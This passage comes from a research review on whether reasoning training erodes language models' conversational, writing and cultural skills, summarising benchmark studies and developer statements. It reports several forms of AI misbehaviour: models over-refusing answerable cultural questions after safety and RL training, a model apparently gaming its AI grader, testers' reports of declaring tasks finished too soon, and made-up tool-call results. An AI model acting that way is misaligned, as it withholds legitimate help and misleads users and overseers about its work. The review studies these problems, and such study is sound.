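The correction is probably too small, because it treats a question the model guessed on as no harder than any other. If a model scores 80% on such a test twice and forgets nothing, it answers 73.3% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, so 5% of all its answers change from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3%. Chance adds equally to the gains, so the difference between gains and losses is more reliable than either count alone.

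### Losses in the "culture" group

Harmon and colleagues grouped their test questions by subject. After reasoning training from base models, forgetting was low for most subjects but much higher for culture. The table compares reasoning models with instruct models made from the same base models. All figures are percentages corrected for guessing.

| Base model | Post-trained model | Culture forgotten | Culture gained | Forgotten overall |
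| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15.2 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 15.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 18.8 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 29.0 | 2.8 | 9.3 |

The models forgot more than they gained, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the instruct models lost nearly as much as the reasoning models, so most of the loss seems to come from post-training in general.

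The group is also narrower than its name suggests. It contains only two tasks, both from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. In "sports understanding", the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in "movie recommendation", it chooses which film would suit someone who liked certain others. Both tasks concern popular culture and have little to do with customs or manners.

Part of the loss may come from the prompts. Those for the base models included a few solved examples before each question, while those for the post-trained models contained only instructions. Examples could help a lot with film recommendations, where it isn't obvious what kind of similarity counts. Harmon and colleagues themselves found that some models appeared to forget far more when tested without examples.

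### Starting from instruct models

Comparisons that start from an instruct model avoid that problem because both versions get the same kind of prompt. Their results on culture are mixed.

| Reasoning model | Culture forgotten | Culture gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIMO-32B | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| S1.1-32B | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 16.4 | 4.0 |
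| OpenCodeReasoner-14B | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| OpenCodeReasoner-7B | 21.8 | 5.1 |

LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B come from the same instruct model, yet one gained on balance and the other lost. The one that gained also did better than the other on IFEval. The two models trained only on code lost the most. They sometimes put their answer inside a Python program or refused to answer with a letter, so some of their losses may be failures to follow instructions. The researchers used a language model to find such answers and report that the overall pattern stayed the same.

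OpenMath2-8B has an even higher figure, 49.9%. The paper lists it among models trained from instruct models, but its starting scores are identical to those of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, so this also seems to be a comparison with a base model.

Across all the reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL, and they think the variety of the training data matters more. This is only weak evidence against the view that the training method causes the harm, because the released models differ in their data and starting points, which Huan and colleagues held constant in their controlled experiment.

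### The language of the thinking trace

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and neither of its two rewards discouraged this. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language consistency reward:

language reward = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

If an English speaker asks a question and 100 words of a 400-word reasoning trace are Chinese, the reward is 0.75, the fraction of words in English. DeepSeek reports that training with this reward made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

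*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) used a similar reward to make a model reason in Japanese. The starting model was a version of Qwen3-8B that had extra pretraining on Japanese text and had already learned to reason in English. After a short round of SFT, RL rewarded Japanese traces as well as correct answers, and soon every trace was in Japanese. The same method failed on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, where only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, and this model almost never reasoned in Japanese.

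Jinnai also provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test of cultural judgement. The training data consisted mostly of mathematics, code and logic problems.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral judgements about everyday life in Japan | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Moral judgements from English-speaking countries, translated into Japanese | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 97.9 | 85.8 |

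The first drop is small, but it is about twice its standard error because the test has 3,992 scenarios. The model also did worse on the translated questions, so Jinnai suspects a general loss of social judgement rather than a loss of knowledge about Japan. That is plausible, but the training also changed the language the model reasons in, and the limit of 4,096 tokens may have cut off some answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the mathematics and code.

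Thinking itself seems to do little harm to cultural knowledge. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with thinking on and off. On CulturalBench, which has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, thinking raised the scores of three Qwen3 models by 2.1 to 2.7 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 4.6. On FORK, a test about food customs, two of the Qwen3 models lost less than a point each and the third gained 3.6.

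Ye and colleagues then trained models to choose the most useful language to think in for each question. The models' scores on CulturalBench rose by 0.7 to 10.4 points. The researchers credit the choice of language, but the training used questions about culture, and some of the models also improved with thinking turned off. Practice with such questions may therefore explain part of the gain.

### Knowing a custom and acting on it

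A model may correctly answer that many Muslims fast during Ramadan and still advise a user to invite a Muslim colleague to lunch that month. Tests of factual knowledge can't detect this kind of mistake.

Another approach is to test whether a model can take the point of view of someone from another country. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) had models answer questions from the World Values Survey as a person from each of 18 countries. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how close they came to each country's most common answers. They also tried adding a summary of the country's norms to the prompt.

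| Model | Without norms | With norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 65.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 68.24 |

The reasoning model did better in the Llama pair and worse in the Qwen pair. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model may have lost something in post-training, but one-point gaps in opposite directions don't indicate a general loss. They also conclude that reasoning models make better use of the norms, but the evidence is weak because the reasoning models gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points more than the instruct models.

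Reasoning can lead a model away from common opinion. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was asked to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. It reasoned about empathy and said it wouldn't mind, although most Americans surveyed objected. The answer represents the average American poorly but is hardly tactless, so agreement with a survey is a doubtful measure of cultural sensitivity.

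*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. It gave ten models realistic situations, such as a guest's conduct at a family event, and asked for judgements or advice with reasons. The models often chose the right answer but justified it badly. GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores.

| What a good explanation had to do | Range across the ten models |
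| --- | --- |
| Include the essential parts of the cultural rule | 0.40–0.55 |
| Refer to the norms of the particular subgroup | 0.39–0.58 |
| Explain what a symbol means in that culture | 0.54–0.79 |
| Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

The first requirement is strict. The models had only two to four sentences, and the judge was to fail any explanation, even a sensible one, that left out an essential part of the reference answer.

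Asking for an explanation also seemed to improve the judgements, with the average rising from 0.67 to 0.74 on a measure that gives each type of answer equal weight. This is some evidence that explicit reasoning helps with cultural questions, even when the reasons are poor. But Vo and Koyejo didn't compare models before and after reasoning training.

No study appears to have measured cultural tact in conversation before and after training on mathematics or code. Kadous and Olsen tested advice to Muslim users in conversation, but only in finished models. Jinnai tested a model before and after training, but used set questions rather than conversation. A better test would have the same model advise users from several countries before and after training on mathematics or code. People from those countries would then judge the replies.

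### Answers that safety training holds back

A model can also fail a cultural test by refusing questions it could answer. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur et al., 2025, revised 2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and the acceptance of gay people. Models with full post-training refused 23.9% of these sensitive questions, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones.

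The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the average human answer:

score = 1 − |model's answer − average human answer| ÷ length of the scale

If people average 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its score is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 3, or 0.6. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at the start of its reply. On the sensitive questions, answers taken from these probabilities scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave openly.

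The gap is small, and the comparison is mostly between different questions, so the refused ones may have been easier. The gap also disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions. Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity while it wrote. Strengthening or weakening a pattern associated with refusal could move the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. With the pattern removed, the model gave the answer its hidden probabilities had favoured.

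They also followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training.

| Stage completed | Sensitive questions refused (%) | Score on sensitive questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 35.7 | 0.667 |

Zahraei and colleagues trace the suppression to preference training, but in this model refusals rose most in the final RL stage. When the model did answer, its accuracy barely changed. It would therefore score lower after RL on a cultural test that counted refusals as wrong answers, even though it still had the knowledge. The researchers didn't test mathematics or code training separately, so the rise in refusals can't be attributed to either.

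Suppression can't explain all of these results. Safety training is an unlikely cause of the losses that Harmon and colleagues found, because it wouldn't obviously make a model refuse questions about films and sport. On 9 of the 29 sensitive questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, so better prompts are unlikely to help with those.

Asking a model how an average person from a country would respond, instead of telling it to be that person, lowered refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6% and made the answers more accurate. GPT-5, a reasoning model, was the most accurate on the sensitive questions and refused them only slightly more often than harmless ones.

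## What released chatbots show

Outside researchers rarely know exactly how a company trained its chatbot, so developers' statements about their own products are useful. OpenAI and DeepSeek have both acknowledged that a reasoning model did worse than their ordinary chat model at some conversational tasks. Companies have little reason to invent such weaknesses, but they seldom publish the measurements that support these statements.

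### OpenAI's first reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a comparison with GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time. Human trainers saw anonymous replies from both models to difficult, open-ended requests and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural language tasks. They preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing", according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

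Blind votes split by type of task are good evidence about how people experience a model. Voters' liking for longer replies can sway the results, but it doesn't easily explain why their preference changed with the task. However, OpenAI did not say how many people voted, so o1's loss on personal writing could be a near tie. OpenAI also said it had not finished making o1 as easy to use as its existing models, so GPT-4o may have won at personal writing because OpenAI had spent longer polishing it.

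Other results from the same period were better for o1-preview. Scale, a company that supplies training data and ranks models, put it first for instruction following with a score of 87.27, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. That test has 1,054 prompts, including requests for brainstorming and help with learning. o1-preview also led Scale's ranking for Spanish, ahead of GPT-4o. The Spanish test covers general conversation and culturally nuanced topics.

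o1-preview was also less likely than GPT-4o to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, o1-preview complied with 97.6% and GPT-4o with 92.4%. OpenAI credits the model's safety results to teaching it OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them. The first widely used reasoning model therefore seems to have been worse at personal writing but not at conversation in general.

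### Where DeepSeek-R1 trailed its chat model

In January 2025, the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* listed four areas in which R1 fell short of V3, DeepSeek's chat model: function calling (asking another program to do something, such as look up the weather), conversations of several turns, complex role-play, and output in JSON, a strict data format. This comparison is closer than OpenAI's because DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1.

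A later version of the paper still lists structured output and tool use as weaknesses, but no longer mentions role-play or long conversations. It says that building an RL environment for structured output and tool use is not hard, and that DeepSeek expected to fix the problem in its next version. A program can check for these remaining weaknesses, for example by testing whether a reply is valid JSON, but it cannot tell whether a character in a role-play is convincing.

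R1's scores on single requests show little sign of a problem. It scored 83.3% on IFEval, compared with 86.1% for V3, a gap of about 1.3 standard errors. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 87.6%, compared with 70.0% for V3. A model can evidently write better single replies than a related model and still be worse at staying in character or sustaining a long conversation.

Some outside evidence supports DeepSeek's list of R1's weaknesses. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), from the independent evaluation organisation METR, covers 76 tasks that test how well a model works on its own. METR found R1 capable at mathematics and programming questions, but it sometimes called functions incorrectly, made up the results of calls or failed to follow instructions. The tasks were mostly technical, so they don't test the weaknesses in role-play or long conversations.

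Another of R1's faults probably has a cause that predates its reasoning training. When a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese, R1 might reason and even reply in English. DeepSeek suspects this happened because the base model had learned mainly from Chinese and English text. If so, a user could reasonably find R1 worse at conversation even though reasoning training didn't create the problem.

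### GPT-5.2: neglect or interference?

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

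GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 had different purposes from the start. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code, though it mentioned better technical writing in the Instant version. A model's technical writing can improve even if users find its prose harder to read.

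Futurism's *Regression to Mean* said Altman's admission raised the question of whether leading models can keep excelling at everything. That would be a worry about interference, in which training on code damages what the model had learned about writing. Altman instead described neglect, in which a developer devotes too little data, computing power or staff time to a skill for the model to learn it well.

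A new chatbot can write worse than its predecessor even if training didn't damage any ability it already had. A company may build the new chatbot from a new base model, which has to learn to write good replies from scratch. If it gets less writing practice than the previous model did, it will write worse. In the invented example below, the previous chatbot scored 75 for writing.

| Cause | Writing before code training | Writing after code training | Writing after repair | Coding before and after repair |
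| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglect | 60 | 60 | 75 | 90 → 90 |
| Interference | 75 | 60 | 75 | 90 → 84 |

If the company releases the model straight after code training, users see a drop from 75 to 60 in both cases, and only the company can tell whether the new model's writing ever reached 75.

The remedies differ. A developer that has neglected writing can collect good examples, ask people which replies they prefer and train on the results. If code training is doing the damage, the same work may restore the writing at some cost to coding, and the next round of code training may undo it. The developer then has to change the code training itself, for instance by mixing writing tasks into it. (Interference need not always be as costly to repair as in the table.)

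Altman's explanation is some evidence of neglect, since the head of OpenAI should know where the company's effort went. But he gave no measurements, and how a company divided its effort does not show what code training did to the model's weights. Neglect and code training may both have contributed. Neglect is also the more reassuring explanation for a company to give, because it implies that more attention will solve the problem.

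### Complaints in 2026

Altman hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5 but gave no date. It is unclear whether they did. Most of the public comments that followed were complaints, about OpenAI and other companies.

The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected posts from Reddit forums about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August. One user complained that models spend half a response "writing poetry" and that only one point in six is relevant. Users of Claude Opus 5 objected to bloated, jargon-filled prose, and one found the model ruder when contradicted. Some Gemini users reported grammatical errors and made-up numbers, which may have different causes from wordiness.

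The posts also differ on whether a better prompt helps. One Claude user kept having to ask for summaries in simpler language, so Claude seems to have returned to a default style after each correction. Another found Claude's copy largely unusable "despite strict restrictions and guidance", which would be harder to explain as a default. Without the prompts and replies, we cannot tell whether Claude had lost an ability in either case.

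These complaints are a reason to run a test, but they don't show how common the problem is. Satisfied users have less reason to post, and The AI Downside is a website devoted to AI's faults. It widened its search from two days to a week because the shorter period yielded too little. But it also quoted users who disagreed, including one who thought capability might be rising while the prose got worse, and it warned that claims of decline are hard to prove without controlled tests.

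A complaint shared by users of three companies' models does not show that reasoning training is the cause, because the companies also train on people's preferences. If the people who vote on replies favour longer ones, preference training could make models wordy without any training on mathematics.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the company's newest models, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient model for everyday work. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers had different complaints in November: the models got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks finished too soon, and gave confusing responses, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience of using the models could still be better.

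Those improvements probably don't account for all of the criticism. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published more than a week after the launch, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) still found that most feedback on Astra was negative. Mowshowitz thinks Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This judgement comes from reading reactions and using the model, not from a blind test.

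Altman again conceded part of the criticism in his launch message, which Mowshowitz quotes. He acknowledged that more work remained on making the models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritize it in upcoming releases. This fits the idea that OpenAI neglected conversation better than the idea that reasoning training interfered with it. So does the launch post, which advertises "a new standard for professional work" and has headings on professional documents, computer use, code, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on conversation.

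There are at least two other possible causes. OpenAI says the new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. If training has taught them to save tokens, their explanations may be confusing because they leave out steps a reader needs. That would be almost the opposite of the wordiness users complained about in August.

Mowshowitz instead suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user intended. In that case, the problem would be the reward, and more attention to writing would not help much if the same kind of grader scored it.

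Astra isn't worse with people in every respect. Mowshowitz also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, about four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz doubts that such measures capture alignment well, but most users would want an assistant to ask before acting.

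OpenAI soon tuned a version of Sol for ordinary chat. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 24 November that this version was rolling out with gains in instruction following, image understanding and web research. If further tuning alone made Sol better at following instructions, neglect becomes a more likely explanation for its earlier shortcomings. Ruling out interference would also require knowing whether the chat version had become worse at coding.

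### What a developer could publish

Successive products may differ in their training data, size, intended personality, safety rules and system prompts. A new instruction in the system prompt to answer thoroughly, for example, could make every reply longer without any training. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2, or GPT-5.2 with Astra, therefore doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of these other differences.

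Developers could isolate the effect of reasoning training because they save checkpoints, copies of a model at different points in its training. The most useful test would compare the checkpoint just before RL on mathematics and code with the one just after it. People would see replies from both without knowing which was which, and vote separately on tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, explaining a mistake or playing a character for twenty turns. Both checkpoints would need the same system prompt, and the voters shouldn't see the thinking traces.

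If the later checkpoint lost at letters of condolence, the RL would have harmed that skill, at least by default. If the two checkpoints tied but both lost to the company's previous chatbot, neglect or some other difference between the products would better explain the loss. Repeating the vote with a prompt that asks for plain, warm writing would show whether the model could still write well.

Such a test needs more votes than one might expect. When two models are about equally good, the standard error of the share of votes that one of them wins is:

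standard error = √(0.25 ÷ number of votes)

With 100 votes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a model that won 47% could easily be as good as its rival. With about 1,100 votes, the standard error is 1.5 points, and 47% would be two standard errors below an even split. The company would need that many votes for every type of task, which is few for a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT.

A decline in conversational quality between two checkpoints might never reach users, because later training could repair it. To check this, a developer could take two copies of the earlier checkpoint, train only one with RL on mathematics and code, put both through the same later stages, and compare the finished models. That would be expensive for a flagship model, but a company could do it with a smaller one. It should also publish the coding scores, to show how much any repair had lowered them.

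DeepSeek has come closest to publishing the first of these tests. The stage-by-stage scores in *DeepSeek-R1* suggest that reasoning training left conversational skills underdeveloped until a later stage, rather than damaging them. R1's AlpacaEval score rose only from 50.1% to 55.8% during the reasoning-focused RL, but from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage, which mixed reasoning problems with general requests.

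But the checkpoint before the reasoning-focused RL had trained on only a few thousand examples, so it had far less conversational skill to lose than a finished chatbot. The preference scores also come from model judges, not people. DeepSeek published no stage-by-stage results for role-play or long conversations, the two conversational weaknesses it had reported in R1.

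## Whether the losses can be prevented

The late rise in DeepSeek-R1's chat scores suggests that changing how a model is trained can give it both reasoning and conversational skills. Several groups have tried such changes and got mostly good results on the skills they chose to measure.

### Practising old skills during reasoning training

One remedy is to keep practising old skills while the model learns new ones. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, do this with a method called RECAP, which they first posted in October 2025. It works in four steps:

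1. The training data mixes reasoning problems with general tasks, such as reading text in an image.
2. The program records a separate loss for each objective, such as correct answers or the right format.
3. It compares the latest stretch of training with the stretch before it, to see which objectives are still improving or fluctuating.
4. It gives those objectives more weight, and gives less to those that have settled.

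The weights come from three formulas:

progress = average loss in the earlier stretch ÷ average loss in the latest stretch

instability = standard deviation of the loss ÷ sum of the two averages

weight ∝ exp((progress + instability) ÷ 5)

The weights are scaled to average 1. Suppose there are only two objectives, format and accuracy. The model has mastered the format, so format has a progress of 1 and an instability of 0. Accuracy has also stopped improving but still fluctuates, with an instability of 0.3. Format then gets a weight of 0.97 and accuracy gets 1.03.

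Phan and colleagues tested RECAP on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The table shows three of their nine benchmarks.

| Training | Outlining objects in images (LISA) | Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Mixed, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
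| Mixed, RECAP's weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

Mixing with equal weights prevented the large loss on LISA, but the model learned less mathematics. With RECAP's weights, it kept the old skill and learned as much mathematics as the model trained on reasoning alone. The weights in the example differ by only a few per cent, and its values are close to those Phan and colleagues observed late in training. The benefit is surprisingly large if the weights differ so little, but they can differ more early in training, when some objectives improve much faster than others.

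RECAP is only indirectly relevant to conversation. Reasoning training alone lowered just two of the nine benchmark scores, both on visual tasks, and none of the benchmarks measures tact or dialogue. Training on conversation during RL would also require a way to score it.

### Thinking before a chat reply

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, scored conversation with a reward model trained on human preferences. They started from base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model first learned to write a thinking trace before its reply, through supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash that included simulated thinking traces. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real users, and the reward model scored only the reply, not the thinking trace.

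For comparison, the researchers gave copies of the same models ordinary chat training, with the same requests and reward model but no thinking traces. The table shows scores after ordinary chat training, then after training with thinking. The chat column averages three benchmarks scored by model judges.

| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 36.8 → 36.4 |
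| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 38.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 61.2 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 63.0 → 60.1 |

Thinking improved the chat scores of all four models and the creative writing of three. In a blind human comparison on 50 requests, people preferred the thinking version of the first model to the ordinary version 62% of the time. That is about 1.7 standard errors above an even split, so it only modestly supports the model judges' ratings.

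On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6% before this training, 72.3% after SFT with thinking traces and 57.1% after RL. Most of the loss therefore came from RL, which used ordinary requests rather than mathematics. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether a reply has obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". RL may change the original model less than SFT does, but it can still weaken a skill that the reward doesn't measure well.

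They also tested whether one RL run could teach both mathematics and chat. The next table shows results for the version of Llama-3.1-8B that thinks before it replies. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means the replies are about as good as GPT-4's.

| Problems used in RL | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
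| Chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half of each | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

RL on mathematics alone barely changed the chat scores. RL on a mixture of mathematics and chat produced nearly 90% of the available gain on both MATH-500 and WildBench, but only about 40% on AlpacaEval. Every run had 120 updates, so the mixed run had about half as much chat training as the chat-only run, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. However, the model learned little mathematics in any of these runs, so the experiment doesn't show how heavy reasoning training would affect chat.

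Adding chat training after reasoning training may work less well. OpenThinker2-7B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning, averaged 37.4 on the chat and writing tests. Chat training with thinking raised its average to 40.5, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 48.3 with the same kind of training. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that teaching reasoning first and chat second isn't enough to produce a model that excels at both.

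### Rewards for instructions and feelings

If a preference model misses commas, a program can check for them instead. *VerIF* (June 2025) uses code to check a reply's length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge requirements such as style. Each part scores 1 if the reply meets all the requirements that part checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. If a user asks for a friendly answer in under 100 words, a curt answer of 80 words earns 0.5.

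The researchers used this reward on about 22,000 instructions, averaging 6.2 requirements each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, rose from 59.9% to 75.6% on IFEval, above the 71.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version of Tulu 3 that had only been through SFT rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. When the researchers dropped the model judge and rewarded only what code could check, Tulu reached 74.7%, even though code can check every instruction in IFEval. They think Tulu had much less to learn from without the judge, because about 78% of the requirements in the training data needed one.

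*VerIF* reports no loss of general ability, and its scores mostly support this. The reasoning model's score rose from 87.0% to 90.0% on primary-school mathematics and fell from 35.0% to 33.6% on olympiad problems. The model became better at following instructions but not at conversation in general. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 16.6% to 15.5%, compared with 37.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for its effect on a simulated user's mood. The user is another language model, DeepSeek-V3, given a personality, a problem and a hidden reason for talking. The simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, in a conversation of up to ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

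The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, with and without a thinking trace before each reply. The table shows the results with PPO, an RL method older than GRPO.

| Training | Empathy (Sentient Benchmark) | MATH-500 | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.3 | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| RLVER without thinking | 61.7 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| RLVER with thinking | 79.2 | 76.6 | 68.6 |

The model with thinking came close to GPT-4o's empathy score of 79.9, and its losses in mathematics and instruction following were small enough to be due to chance. Thinking also made it better at showing empathy and recognising what the user needed, while the version without thinking was better at suggesting solutions. This is further evidence against the idea that a thinking trace makes replies cold.

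The rise in empathy is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The trained model may have learned specifically what gets good responses from DeepSeek-V3. Its score fell to 59.6 when the simulated user was more demanding and reserved, although it improved at ordinary small talk, from 37.8 to 62.1. The experiment shows that a model can learn empathy without losing much mathematical ability, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no special reasoning training, so it remains unclear whether the same method would repair a reasoning model.

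### How developers arrange the training

Developers have to combine many such rewards in one product, and one approach is to train on them in sequence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia did this with two models built on Qwen3 base models. After SFT, Nvidia trained the models with RL on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and finally software engineering.

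Preference training came first because it made the models less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit. It used no mathematics problems. When early experiments included them, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. The table compares scores after SFT with scores after all the RL stages.

| Model | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) |
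| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, with a thinking switch | 70.0 → 87.9 | 70.8 → 90.2 | 72.8 → 80.1 | 56.7 → 71.1 |
| 14B, always thinking | 76.9 → 89.5 | 69.8 → 81.9 | 81.1 → 83.3 | 63.1 → 74.6 |

Both models improved at chat, following instructions, mathematics and code. (The 8B model's IFEval score after SFT is with thinking off, and its final score is from whichever mode did better.) Comparing only the start and end can't show whether the mathematics and code stages undid some of the earlier gains, but the developers also tested the models after each stage and report that later stages rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier ones.

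Nvidia did have to repair losses while training its next model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that scores can fall as the RL tasks become more varied and complex. To recover them, they keep the best intermediate version of the model for each subject and use it as a teacher. The current model writes its own answers, and training brings its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. This should cause less forgetting than ordinary SFT because the model trains on answers it would give now. They also moved preference training later, so there is probably no single correct order for the training stages.

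Nemotron-Cascade 2 starts from the same base model as an earlier Nvidia product, Nemotron-3-Nano, which makes the two recipes easier to compare.

| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMO AnswerBench) | 70.4 | 79.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard v2) | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Long conversations (MultiChallenge) | 38.5 | 45.3 |

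The newer recipe was better at both reasoning and conversation, which suggests that one doesn't always come at the other's expense. But Nemotron-Cascade 2 is still weak in long conversations. On MultiChallenge, it scored well below the 60.0 of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size that did worse on the olympiad problems.

Developers can also release separate models for instant replies and for thinking. Alibaba first released Qwen3 as a set of models with a thinking switch, then returned to separate versions. According to Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, the dedicated thinking models reasoned significantly better than the combined ones. With separate models, a developer doesn't have to balance the two kinds of training, but each request then has to be matched to the right model. GPT-5 used a router for this.

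Nvidia's own results suggest that separate models aren't necessary. After supervised fine-tuning, its combined 8B model scored 83.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8% for a version that always reasons before answering, and it followed instructions better. The developers credit this to training data that included answers to the same general requests in both modes, and to preference training in which each mode made up half of every batch.

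A developer can also train two models separately and then merge their weights, as *RAIN-Merging* did to improve instruction following. One success with a specially adapted method does not show that merging is a reliable remedy, and the test did not cover warmth or tact.

### The cost of warmth

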